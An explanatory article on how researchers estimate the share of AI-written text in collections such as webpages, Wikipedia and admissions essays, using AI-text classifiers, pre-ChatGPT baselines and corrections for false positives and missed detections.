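# Estimating how much text is written with language models, using AI-text classifiers and text from before ChatGPT

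## What AI-text classifiers do, and how measuring a whole collection differs from judging one text

An AI-text classifier, or detector, is a program that scores a piece of writing for signs that a language model wrote or edited it. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them produce text of their own. Most people know classifiers from the classroom, where teachers use them to check individual essays. Researchers also run them over thousands or millions of webpages, news articles or company documents, and use the number flagged to estimate how much of the collection language models helped to write.

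Counting the texts a classifier flags is not enough to establish how much of a collection was written with AI. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language webpages sampled in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share at about 24% of pages in all languages a month later. Both studies drew their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used a free classifier called Open Pangram. But they kept different pages, and only the second study corrected for the classifier's mistakes.

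### Two ways to build a classifier

The two main kinds of classifier are those that measure how predictable a text is to a language model and those that learn from examples labeled "human" or "AI".

Predictability works like this. A language model goes through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and before each token it assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If the tokens that actually follow had high probabilities, the text was predictable. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of those probabilities over the $L$ tokens of the text:

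$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Text from language models tends to have lower perplexity than text written by people, but perplexity alone is a poor test. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer contains words that rarely occur together, so a language model that isn't given the request assigns it high perplexity, and a simple perplexity test classifies it as human-written.

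Their classifier, Binoculars, gets round this with a second, closely related model. It calculates how surprising one model's predictions are to the other over the same text, a quantity they call cross-perplexity, which serves as an estimate of how much surprise the subject matter would cause anyway. The score is the ratio of the two:

$$B = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}}$$

A low ratio suggests that a language model wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, under the cut-off of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly flagged it as AI-written. Binoculars works without being trained on samples of AI text, and in the 2024 tests it detected over 90% of ChatGPT's output at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

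People write predictable prose too, so detectors that rely on predictability can mistake it for AI text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so real AI involvement made the essays look more human. These detectors may also be getting worse at catching text from newer language models. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binoculars, set to a 1% false-positive rate, caught 42% of AI-written essays and about 1% of AI-written product reviews. The exact figures deserve some caution because a competitor ran the test and used a different pair of models inside Binoculars from the pair its developers recommend.

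Pangram, a commercial product, is a trained classifier. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, started with about 28 million human documents, none later than 2021. They had language models write "mirrors" of some of these, texts that closely match the human ones in content, so that the classifier would have to learn differences in style rather than topic. To focus the training on the human texts that look most like AI text, they then ran an early version of the classifier over the large human pool, added the documents it wrongly flagged and their mirrors to the training set, and trained again.

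GPTZero is another commercial product. Adam and colleagues, who built it, describe a neural network that learns from labelled text and sorts documents into human, AI and mixed, but the research group Epoch AI still describes it as a perplexity tool.

A third option is to ask a general-purpose model whether AI wrote a text, which has become a serious alternative only in the past few months. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave current models a single text and a plain prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 both caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, with almost no false alarms.

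### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Every classifier gives a text a numerical score. Someone picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every text whose score goes past it. Open Pangram's scores run from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew Research Center flagged any page that scored 0.2 or more. Low Binoculars scores indicate AI, so Binoculars flags texts that score below the threshold.

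Schnell points out that a score of 0.98 may be an estimated fraction of AI-like sentences, or a raw model output rescaled to look like a probability. It usually doesn't mean there is a 98% chance that a machine wrote the text.

Raising the threshold makes a classifier wrongly flag fewer human texts but miss more AI texts (Jabarian and Imas, 2025, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*). The right threshold therefore depends on the purpose, and one that suits a disciplinary panel may be a bad choice for a survey.

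Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, of which language models wrote 1,000. Suppose also that a classifier correctly flags 80% of the documents language models wrote and wrongly flags 2% of the documents people wrote.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Human-written | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 980 | 9,020 | 10,000 |

The *prevalence* is the true share of AI documents, 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. Researchers want to know this number but cannot observe it. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human documents that the classifier flags, 180 out of 9,000. The *sensitivity* is the share of AI documents that it flags, 800 out of 1,000. Researchers see only the bottom row, which shows that 980 of the 10,000 documents were flagged, a *flagged share* of 9.8%.

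The flagged share of 9.8% is close to the true 10% because the classifier's 180 false flags nearly offset the 200 AI documents it missed. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when prevalence is near 9%. In a collection with no AI text, the same classifier would still flag 2% of documents, and in a collection where the true share was 40%, it would flag about 33%. If AI use rose from none to 40%, the raw flagged share would therefore start too high, end too low, and make the growth look smaller than it was.

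A more accurate classifier does not necessarily fix this. One that never flags a human document but still catches 80% of the AI ones makes 200 mistakes instead of 380, yet its flagged share is 8%, which is further from the truth. Social scientists knew of this problem long before ChatGPT. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warned that a method can classify most individual documents correctly and still give badly biased proportions. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, add that the bias from classifying and counting can grow even as accuracy on individual documents improves.

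### One author or ten thousand documents

In this collection, 180 of the 980 flagged documents, or 18%, were written by people who used no AI, and the classifier's output doesn't show which ones. If one of the flagged documents is a student's essay, punishing the student would mean accepting an 18% chance that they are innocent, which few people would find acceptable.

The chance that a flagged essay is AI-written also depends on how common AI text is in the whole collection. Schnell gives the example of a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI essays. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are, then out of 10,000 essays it flags about 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flag is correct about 16% of the time.

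Even a very low error rate can make a false accusation likely enough to matter when the same person is tested many times. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) reports a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, which assumes that Pangram's advertised rate of one false positive in 10,000 is correct. At that rate, a student who hands in 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years would have a 5 to 10% chance of at least one false accusation. In a survey of 10,000 documents, the same rate would produce about one false positive, too few to noticeably change the estimate.

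That contrast is the main reason a classifier can be unfit to judge a person and still be good enough to measure a collection. To measure a collection, researchers need to know roughly how many flags are wrong, but not which ones. If the 9,000 human documents in the table were replaced with another 9,000 of the same sort, the false flags would fall on different authors, but chance alone would usually leave their number between about 150 and 210. Researchers can estimate and correct for an error this steady. Given the two error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction, a formula from epidemiology, converts the 980 flags into an estimate of 1,000 machine-written documents.

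Real classifiers show the same pattern. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and Pangram's commercial model. The two models disagreed on about one page in 25, which would be alarming if the goal were to judge individual pages, but their estimates of the overall share of AI text were reasonably close. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares rival products on 1,000 articles. Of the 500 that Pangram labelled AI, GPTZero labelled 108 human.

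This works only if two conditions hold. The error rates must be accurate for the documents being studied, since a rate measured on polished essays may be wrong for product pages. The classifier must also flag AI text at a different rate from human text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a trial of two off-the-shelf classifiers on sentences from conference reviews, mixed so that the true AI share was known. One flagged 99.5% of the sentences whether the true share was 5% or 20%, and the other flagged almost none. No correction can recover the true share from such results, because the flagged share gives no information about it.

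It is debatable in late 2026 how much the two uses still differ. Requarth first argued that detection was only good for population-level work, but withdrew that claim in April after going back to the technical literature, and now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram Labs, found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. The team also left out messy material of the kind common in samples of the open web, such as old web snippets with AI summaries attached. The case for caution in judging individuals is weaker than it was in 2023, but in its *Model Card for Pangram 3.3*, Pangram Labs still acknowledges a non-zero error rate and the harm that a false accusation can do.

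### Why the launch of ChatGPT is the dividing line

To remove false positives from an estimate, researchers need documents that they can be confident people wrote. Asking authors is impractical for a million webpages, so researchers use documents from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Language models and some writing tools built on them existed earlier, but very few people used them for ordinary writing, so nearly every flag on a document from before that date is a mistake.

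The Pew data fit this reading. In each half of 2021 and 2022, Open Pangram flagged between 1.0% and 1.1% of pages on .com domains. It flagged 1.6% in the first half of 2023, 2.8% in the second, and 9.4% in the samples from 2026. Pew Research Center treats the roughly 1% flagged in 2021 and 2022 as largely misclassified human writing.

Many researchers set their cutoff for human text some time before ChatGPT's launch. Jabarian and Imas took their human passages from before 2020, and Visokay and colleagues used web crawls from before 2022 to study false positives. The cutoff should apply to the date someone wrote the document, because an archive may copy a page years later.

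To estimate how much of a collection was written with language models, researchers first run the classifier on comparable documents from before ChatGPT's launch. The share it flags is its false-positive rate. They then run it on texts that language models are known to have produced, and the share it flags there is its sensitivity. Finally, they run it on the collection and use the two rates to calculate what prevalence would produce the observed flagged share.

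### Who makes these estimates

Academics produce many of the estimates of how much text is AI-written, sometimes using commercial classifiers such as GPTZero. GPTZero's website lists a study in which Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff used GPTZero and Binoculars together and found significant AI-generated content in as many as 5% of 2,909 new Wikipedia articles. Other estimates come from Pew Research Center, a non-profit that doesn't sell a classifier, and from marketing firms. One of these firms, Graphite, sells search-marketing services, so its customers have a stake in whether AI-written articles are worth producing.

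The companies that make classifiers have the most obvious commercial interest, because alarm about AI text is good for sales. The Decoder (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Pangram's annual revenue grew 35-fold in a year. According to Requarth, four Pangram employees co-authored the study of American newspapers, which used Pangram for its counts. The company's own *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%.

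Outside tests give such claims some support. Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflict of interest, found that Pangram's false-positive rate was at or below 1% in every genre they tried. When Epoch AI tested 495 human passages, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. But the studies by Pew and by Visokay and colleagues, as well as the newspaper study, all rely on classifiers from one company, even though some of the researchers are independent of it. Open Pangram is free to download, so anyone who doubts the company's error rates can run it on pages from 2021 and count how many it flags.

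## Deciding what to count, and choosing the documents and the classifier

A claim that 10% of a collection is AI-written could mean that one document in ten contains some AI text, or that language models produced a tenth of all the words. These two figures can differ widely, so researchers have to decide what to count before they score any documents.

### Documents, sentences or words

Most surveys count documents. In a collection of eight human-written articles of 1,200 words each and two AI-written articles of 300 words each, language models wrote 20% of the documents but only about 6% of the words. Counting documents suits a question about how many writers use language models, while counting words shows how much AI text someone would read if they read the whole collection.

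Classifiers usually score a long document in pieces, called windows, so researchers who count documents need a rule for combining the scores. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) puts a book in its "no AI" group only if the classifier Pangram labelled every window human-written. A book with up to 25% of its windows flagged has "light" AI text, and a book with more than that has "substantial" AI text. Requiring every window to be labelled human-written is risky for long books, because each extra window adds a chance of error. If a classifier wrongly flagged one human-written window in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, a human-written book of 300 windows would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag. Such errors are much less likely to push a book over the 25% threshold.

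Counting sentences or words makes such a rule unnecessary, but the classifier then has to find where the AI text starts and stops. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), written for a company that sells an AI writing tool, reports that Pangram 4 labels every token and then smooths the labels into stretches of at least about two sentences. Pangram's maker acknowledges that a passage sometimes gets a different label when scored alone.

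Some texts have no correct label. If a person writes one paragraph and a language model writes the next, every word has a clear author. But if a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, the ideas are the person's and the wording is largely the model's. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) argue in *EditLens* that labelling each word "human" or "AI" makes no sense in that case, and propose measuring how heavily a model edited the text as a whole.

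### How much AI involvement counts

Editing with language models is too common to ignore. In an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, cited by Thai and colleagues, about two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to the user's own text. An older version of Pangram gave nearly all AI-polished texts a score close to 0 or 1, however light or heavy the polishing was. EditLens, which Thai and colleagues built mostly at Pangram Labs, gives a graded score instead. Open Pangram, the classifier used in the Pew study, is a small version of EditLens.

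To train EditLens, the team collected human-written reviews, stories, news articles and educational webpages from before the spread of language models. They had three language models edit these texts, drawing on 303 instructions such as "Make this more formal", and also write AI counterparts from scratch. They then measured how far each new text had moved from its original. One of their measures turns both texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculates the cosine distance $d$ between them. They converted that distance into a training target $t$:

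$$t=\begin{cases}0 & d\le 0.03\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-0.03}{0.12} & 0.03<d<0.15\\[6pt] 1 & d\ge 0.15\end{cases}$$

An added comma or a corrected typo leaves the distance under 0.03, so the text still counts as fully human. At 0.15, the text is about as far from the original as text a model wrote from scratch, so it counts as fully AI. A distance of 0.09, halfway between the two, gives a target of 0.5. EditLens learns to estimate the target from the edited text alone, because in practice nobody has the original.

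The distance only approximates what readers would call heavy editing. The team checked it by showing 100 pairs of edits to three people with long exposure to AI writing and asking which edit in each pair was heavier. Agreement between the three people and the distance measure was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is decent but still leaves some disagreement.

When a classifier gives a graded score, the threshold determines what counts as AI text. For one version of EditLens, the best threshold was 0.039 for separating untouched human writing from text with any AI involvement, and 0.960 for separating fully AI-generated text from everything else. In a collection of 70 human documents, 20 AI-edited ones and 10 fully generated ones, a perfect classifier would label 30% as AI text if edited documents count, and 10% if only fully generated ones do.

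Bestvater and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.2 so that Open Pangram's results would closely match those of the commercial Pangram 3.3. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), which also uses a version of EditLens, treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited, and higher scores as AI-generated. If those boundaries also hold for Open Pangram, the Pew figure of 10% includes most pages that a model noticeably edited, as well as those it wrote. But thresholds don't carry over between products. Pangram 3.3, for example, counts scores up to 0.25 as human.

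Some kinds of AI help raise the score much more than others. When Thai and colleagues applied nine of Grammarly's preset instructions to human texts, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. When experts revised AI-written texts, the score fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. A middling score can therefore come from a person's draft that a model edited or a model's draft that a person edited.

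A single score also doesn't show how the editing is spread through a text, since one rewritten paragraph and a light polish throughout can give the same score. *MixDetect* (2026) scores individual words and measures separately how much of a text a model edited and how heavily it edited those parts. Its overall scores rank texts much as EditLens does (the correlations are 0.91 and 0.94), so it is mainly useful for showing what kind of editing produced a total.

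Researchers do not agree on a definition of AI text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) points out that existing datasets are often built on their own criteria, which are sometimes unstated. In the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, a text counted as AI prose if a language model had edited it at all, even where the median edit changed 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only if it was edited more heavily, so the team left Pangram out of that comparison.

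The "mixed" group in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* combines Pangram's labels "Mixed", "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI", so it includes both articles that seem to be partly AI-written and articles whose classification was uncertain. How a study counts such labels can change its results. When Epoch AI tested Pangram on AI passages imitating particular authors, counting "Mixed" as a detection lowered the miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1%.

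Researchers also need to decide whether to count AI translations. If a person writes an article in Polish and a language model translates it into English, the English version is arguably both human-written and AI-written. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the makers of Pangram 4.1 list AI translations as outside its scope, so researchers who want to count them need to test separately how the classifier handles them.

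### Everything that exists, or only what is new

The *stock* is everything in a collection on a given date. The *flow* is what people published during a given period. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 documents, of which 3,000 appeared after ChatGPT's launch. Language models wrote 35% of the new documents and none of the old ones. The archive then holds 1,050 AI-written documents, and the AI share of the stock is

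$$0.30\times 0.35+0.70\times 0=0.105,$$

or 10.5%. "A tenth of the archive is AI-written" and "a third of new documents are AI-written" are both correct.

Suppose another 3,000 documents arrive the next year, and language models again wrote 35% of them. The stock figure rises to 2,100 out of 13,000, or about 16%, even though writers are using AI at the same rate as before. A rising stock figure is therefore weak evidence that adoption is still growing. But the stock is the better measure of what a search engine or a reader of the archive will find.

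The Pew study shows a similar gap. The share was 10% among all the pages sampled in July 2026, but 35% among those with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch. Only 10 to 15% of pages had a date the researchers could read, and dated pages are not a random sample of the web. The 35% also covers more than three and a half years of publishing. To measure how much people use AI now, researchers would need to count only documents from the latest month or quarter.

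### Choosing and preparing the documents

Researchers draw their sample from a *sampling frame*, a list or archive of the documents that could be chosen. The results apply only to that frame. For example, Common Crawl keeps only publicly accessible pages, so it probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins. A larger sample from the same archive would not fix that.

The simplest method gives every document the same chance of selection. Bestvater and colleagues sampled 10,000 English-language pages this way from each of 49 crawls. If 10% of a sample that size is flagged, the margin of sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points either way. But a random sample may contain very few documents from small groups. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the frame into groups and drawing a set number of documents from each.

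unslop (2026), the maker of another classifier, sampled about 25 papers a month from each of ten fields on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before journal publication. Over the year to July 2026 it flagged 65% of papers in computer science and 0.7% in mathematics. The plain average of the ten fields is about 33%, but that treats every field as equally large. To get a figure for all papers, each field's flagged share $p_h$ has to be multiplied by that field's share $W_h$ of the whole frame, and the results added up:

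$$p=\sum_h W_h\,p_h$$

If computer science made up 40% of papers and the other nine fields split the rest evenly, the overall share would be about 44%. Leaving out the weights can therefore change the estimate far more than chance error does.

Researchers also need each document's text as it read on the date they assign to it. A paper first posted in 2023 may have gained AI-edited paragraphs in a 2026 revision, so scoring the latest version would make AI use appear to start too early. A similar revision to a 2021 paper would inflate the measured false-positive rate. unslop avoided both problems by downloading the first version of every paper. For webpages, the nearest equivalent is the earliest archived copy.

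The results also depend on which part of each document researchers score, so they should use the same part for every year. unslop scored the full body of each paper because scoring only the abstract can miss AI use. It had found a paper whose abstract scored below 20% while the body scored above 70%.

Very short texts contain little evidence for a classifier to use. Pangram (2026) required at least 75 words for version 3.1, and Kharisma gives 50 as the minimum for Pangram 4. A minimum length also changes what the survey covers, since it may remove most product reviews while keeping nearly all news articles. Researchers should report what share of documents they dropped and check whether it changes from year to year.

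Menus, cookie notices and standard legal text can also distort scores. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pangram 3.3* that lists, reference sections, technical manuals and templated writing are more prone to false positives than other text. They advise removing headers and footers and using raw text rather than PDFs where possible. Stripping the code from a webpage leaves its menus behind, because they are also text.

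Finally, researchers should score every year with the same version of the classifier, which is difficult with a commercial product. Pangram Labs released Pangram 3.3 on 13 May 2026, changed how it divides long documents two days later, and on 18 May shipped a bug fix that altered at most just under 3% of predictions. Even a change that small could hide a real rise of one or two percentage points. Pangram 3 was due to remain available only until 30 September 2026, so anyone extending a survey that used it has to score the old documents again with a newer version. Researchers can avoid this by keeping their own copy of a downloadable classifier such as Open Pangram.

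### The Jabarian and Imas audit

Jabarian and Imas compared four classifiers in August 2025, three commercial (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and one open (a RoBERTa model trained to recognise text from GPT-2, a language model from 2019). Their 1,992 human passages consisted of 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a version of every passage with similar content and length.

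For each classifier and genre, Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate. The table groups their results by length. Long passages are novels and résumés, averaging roughly 800 to 1,000 words. Medium passages are news and blogs, at about 200 to 460 words, and short ones are reviews, at about 80 to 130. Each range in the table runs from the best to the worst result across genres and, for missed AI text, also across the four generating models.

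| Classifier | Long: false positives | Long: missed | Medium: false positives | Medium: missed | Short: false positives | Short: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0–0.1% | 0–1.0% | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2.0% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.6% | 0–0.3% | 0–2.1% | 1.7–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–0.5% | 0–3.2% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7.0% |
| RoBERTa | 53–69% | 0.5–22% | 65–78% | 6–29% | 31–52% | 17–51% |

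These numbers overstate the accuracy of all four products, because Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds on the passages they used for the test. The best threshold for Pangram was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels, and a survey of mixed documents could not easily switch between them. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of AI passages, depending on which model had written them. OriginalityAI missed 2.7% of Gemini's passages but 37% of those from Claude Opus 4. This variation is especially bad for a survey, because researchers rarely know which models people used and so cannot tell how much AI text they are missing.

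Performance fell further on passages under 50 words. Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% on restaurant reviews of this length. It also missed 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4, though that appears to be two out of nine. GPTZero missed 44% of the same passages. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of these very short texts, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison.

Different classifiers score text on different scales, so using the same threshold for all of them is a poor way to compare them. Jabarian and Imas suggest first fixing a maximum false-positive rate, which they call a policy cap, and then setting each classifier's threshold to stay within it. The best classifier is the one that misses the least AI text. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the cap without losing much sensitivity. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did much better with a cap of 1%.

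The strictest cap tested on the false positive rate was 0.01%, at which Pangram still missed only about 1% of the text from most models. But that cap allows one error in 10,000 human passages, and the test had only 1,992, too few to measure a rate that low. In practice, the cap meant no false positives in this sample.

A survey can set the classifier's threshold in the same way, using its own documents. For example, unslop set its threshold so that 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022 scored above it, and reports that the classifier catches 85% of AI-written academic text at that setting.

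Models generated all of the audit's AI passages in full, and the researchers scored each passage before and after running it through a tool designed to disguise AI text. The audit gives no error rates for human drafts that a model edited. Half the human passages came from novels, so the overall averages would be a poor guide to webpages or company reports.

### Tests since the audit

Pangram has changed considerably since then. Glickenhaus and colleagues, who built Pangram 4, report that it misses 0.34% of AI text and has a false-positive rate of 0.0041%. Kharisma, citing the company's documentation, says the false-positive rate was measured on a million English web texts and the miss rate on about 520,000 texts by 26 models. The previous version missed 1.99% of the same AI texts. Pangram 4 does worse in some other languages, missing 5.3% of AI text in Urdu.

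Glickenhaus and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.9916, which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Their two error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.996, so the three figures cannot all come from the same scores on the same texts.

In August 2026 Kharisma could find no outside test of Pangram 4, and calculated that confirming the company's figure for its false-positive rate would take about 73,000 human-written texts. Larger tests have followed, but none has used that many texts. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 webpages from the crawls they used to study false positives, and it flagged two, or about 1 in 10,000. That result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 in 10,000, about nine times the company's figure. The difference hardly matters for a survey that expects to find 10% or more AI text.

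Cost is now a bigger obstacle. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was the cheapest of the commercial products, at about 2.3 cents a passage. Pangram 4 costs 5 cents per 100 words through the service that researchers use for bulk scoring. For 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words, Desai and colleagues report a cost of $376 with the newer Pangram 4.1 and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model that performed about as well. At those rates, scoring 490,000 such documents, the number of pages in the Pew study, would cost about $184,000 with Pangram 4.1 and $13,000 with Sol.

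Visokay and colleagues kept the cost down by running the free classifier on their full sample and Pangram 4 on only part of it. They drew 670 pages at random from each of 30 crawls and capped each page at 750 words. Running Pangram on these pages would cost no more than about $7,500 at list price.

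## Measuring false positives on text written before ChatGPT

A classifier's published error rates were measured on other sets of documents, so researchers have to measure its false-positive rate on the kind of document they are surveying, using text from before ChatGPT's launch.

### Building the baseline

The old documents should match the new ones in kind, source and length. A survey of a newspaper's 2026 articles, for example, should use the same newspaper's articles from 2020 and 2021, with a similar spread of lengths. Researchers then clean both sets in the same way and run the same version of the classifier on them, with the same threshold.

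Cleaning text before scoring it can change how many documents a classifier labels as AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used a language model to strip leftover formatting, headers and essay questions from application essays before scoring them. This changed the label of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. If they had cleaned only the newer essays, the false-positive rate on the older ones could have come out too high.

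Each subgroup needs its own count of false positives, because a low average can hide a high rate in one group. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) set each classifier's threshold so that 0.1% of 3,000 human texts from eight genres scored above it, then ran the classifiers on 7,521 other human texts. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 0.28% of these overall. In its worst genre, the upper limit on its false-positive rate was 1.44%, which corresponds to 8 flags in 1,000 texts, or eight times the intended rate.

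Researchers can use text from before ChatGPT to find the threshold that produces a chosen false-positive rate, as Cui and colleagues did, or to measure the false-positive rate at a given threshold. Many commercial products return a label, and researchers who use that label can only measure the rate.

The choice of threshold can greatly change how much AI text a classifier catches in unusual material. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, tested Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs written in LaTeX. At its default threshold, Pangram caught 36% of the proofs that leading AI models wrote. When the team instead set the threshold to flag 0.1% of 3,000 human-written passages, Pangram caught 87.5%. The default was therefore much stricter than it needed to be for a 0.1% false-positive rate on this material. But 0.1% of 3,000 is only three passages, so the true false-positive rate at the new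 threshold could easily be twice as high. For their own detector, Huang and colleagues used about 350,000 human passages, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01% was based on about 35 flagged passages.

Researchers who tune a threshold on one set of old documents need a second set to check it.

### How many documents are needed

Suppose a classifier flags none of $n$ human texts. Its false-positive rate could still be above zero, because a rare mistake may not turn up in a small sample. If the true rate is $p$ and the mistakes are independent, the chance of seeing no flags is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

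$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| False-positive rate to rule out | Human texts needed, with no flags |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 |

The blog post *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* describes a university teacher running Pangram on 278 reading responses that students wrote before ChatGPT's launch. Pangram labelled all of them human, which by the rule above only excludes false positive rates above about 1.1%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for both Pangram and GPTZero after neither flagged any of 200 human texts, but the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

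A false-positive rate of 1% matters more when less of the text is AI-written. In the teacher's course, Pangram flagged 42% of the responses sampled from autumn 2025, so that rate would hardly change the conclusion. In a collection where Pangram flagged only 2%, half the flags could be mistakes.

Confirming a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 texts, provided the classifier flags none of them. A single flag raises the upper bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6 in 10,000. A classifier whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would average three flags in a sample of this size and would produce none only 5% of the time. Kharisma's figure of 73,000 texts to confirm Pangram 4's advertised rate comes from the same rule.

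The rule applies to each subgroup separately. If researchers divide 3,000 clean documents into ten groups of 300, they can rule out a rate of 0.1% for the whole collection but only 1% for each group. Measured rates also vary more in small groups. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of pre-ChatGPT articles each month. That variation may be chance, since two false positives in a month with 90 articles would give 2.2%. Pooling the months gives a steadier figure.

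The documents also need to be independent of one another. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives on old webpages clustered within sites, which suggests that the sites' templates triggered the classifier, rather than what people had written. Researchers may therefore learn little more from a thousand pages of one online shop than from a single page. It's better to take a few documents from each of many sites or authors.

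### New Wikipedia articles

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, give an early example of setting a threshold to a chosen false positive rate. They set GPTZero and Binoculars to flag no more than 1% of 2,965 English Wikipedia articles from before March 2022, the date they give for the release of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT. They then ran both detectors on 2,909 articles created in August 2024.

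GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.4%, and Binoculars flagged 96, or 3.3%. Subtracting the 1% baseline from GPTZero's result gave an estimate of 4.4%. Brooks and colleagues call this a lower bound because they did not estimate how many AI-written articles the classifiers missed. Binoculars flagged 31 of the old articles, or 1.0%, but GPTZero flagged 39, or 1.3%, which is slightly above the intended 1%, so the estimate should be nearer 4.0%.

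The overlap between the two classifiers is strong evidence that most of the extra flags were correct. No old article got a flag from both, which is about what we would expect if their mistakes were independent, since chance would then produce an overlap of less than one article. Both classifiers flagged 45 of the new articles, compared with about five expected by chance. Visokay and colleagues found the same independence in a much larger sample. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Binoculars and Open Pangram both flagged 5,278 pages, compared with 5,422 expected by chance. Counting only documents that two unrelated classifiers both flag would therefore remove most false positives, though it would also miss more AI text.

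Old and new Wikipedia articles are not perfectly comparable. The old ones had been through years of editing, and articles with more edits tended to get slightly higher AI scores. The language models inside Binoculars had also been trained on Wikipedia, and Binoculars is known to flag text from its models' training data. Both problems would raise the false-positive rate on old articles and so make the estimate for new ones too low.

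Translation could make the estimate too high. Binoculars flagged 57 Italian Wikipedia articles that one contributor had translated from French, while GPTZero flagged none of them. If contributors relied more on machine translation in 2024 than in earlier years, that would explain some of the rise in flagged articles.

### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

Isley and colleagues measured false positives at fixed labels. They obtained 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy from six admissions cycles, 2020 to 2025. Each application included at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. Applicants had to write the essays themselves, and from 2023 the program explicitly banned generative AI.

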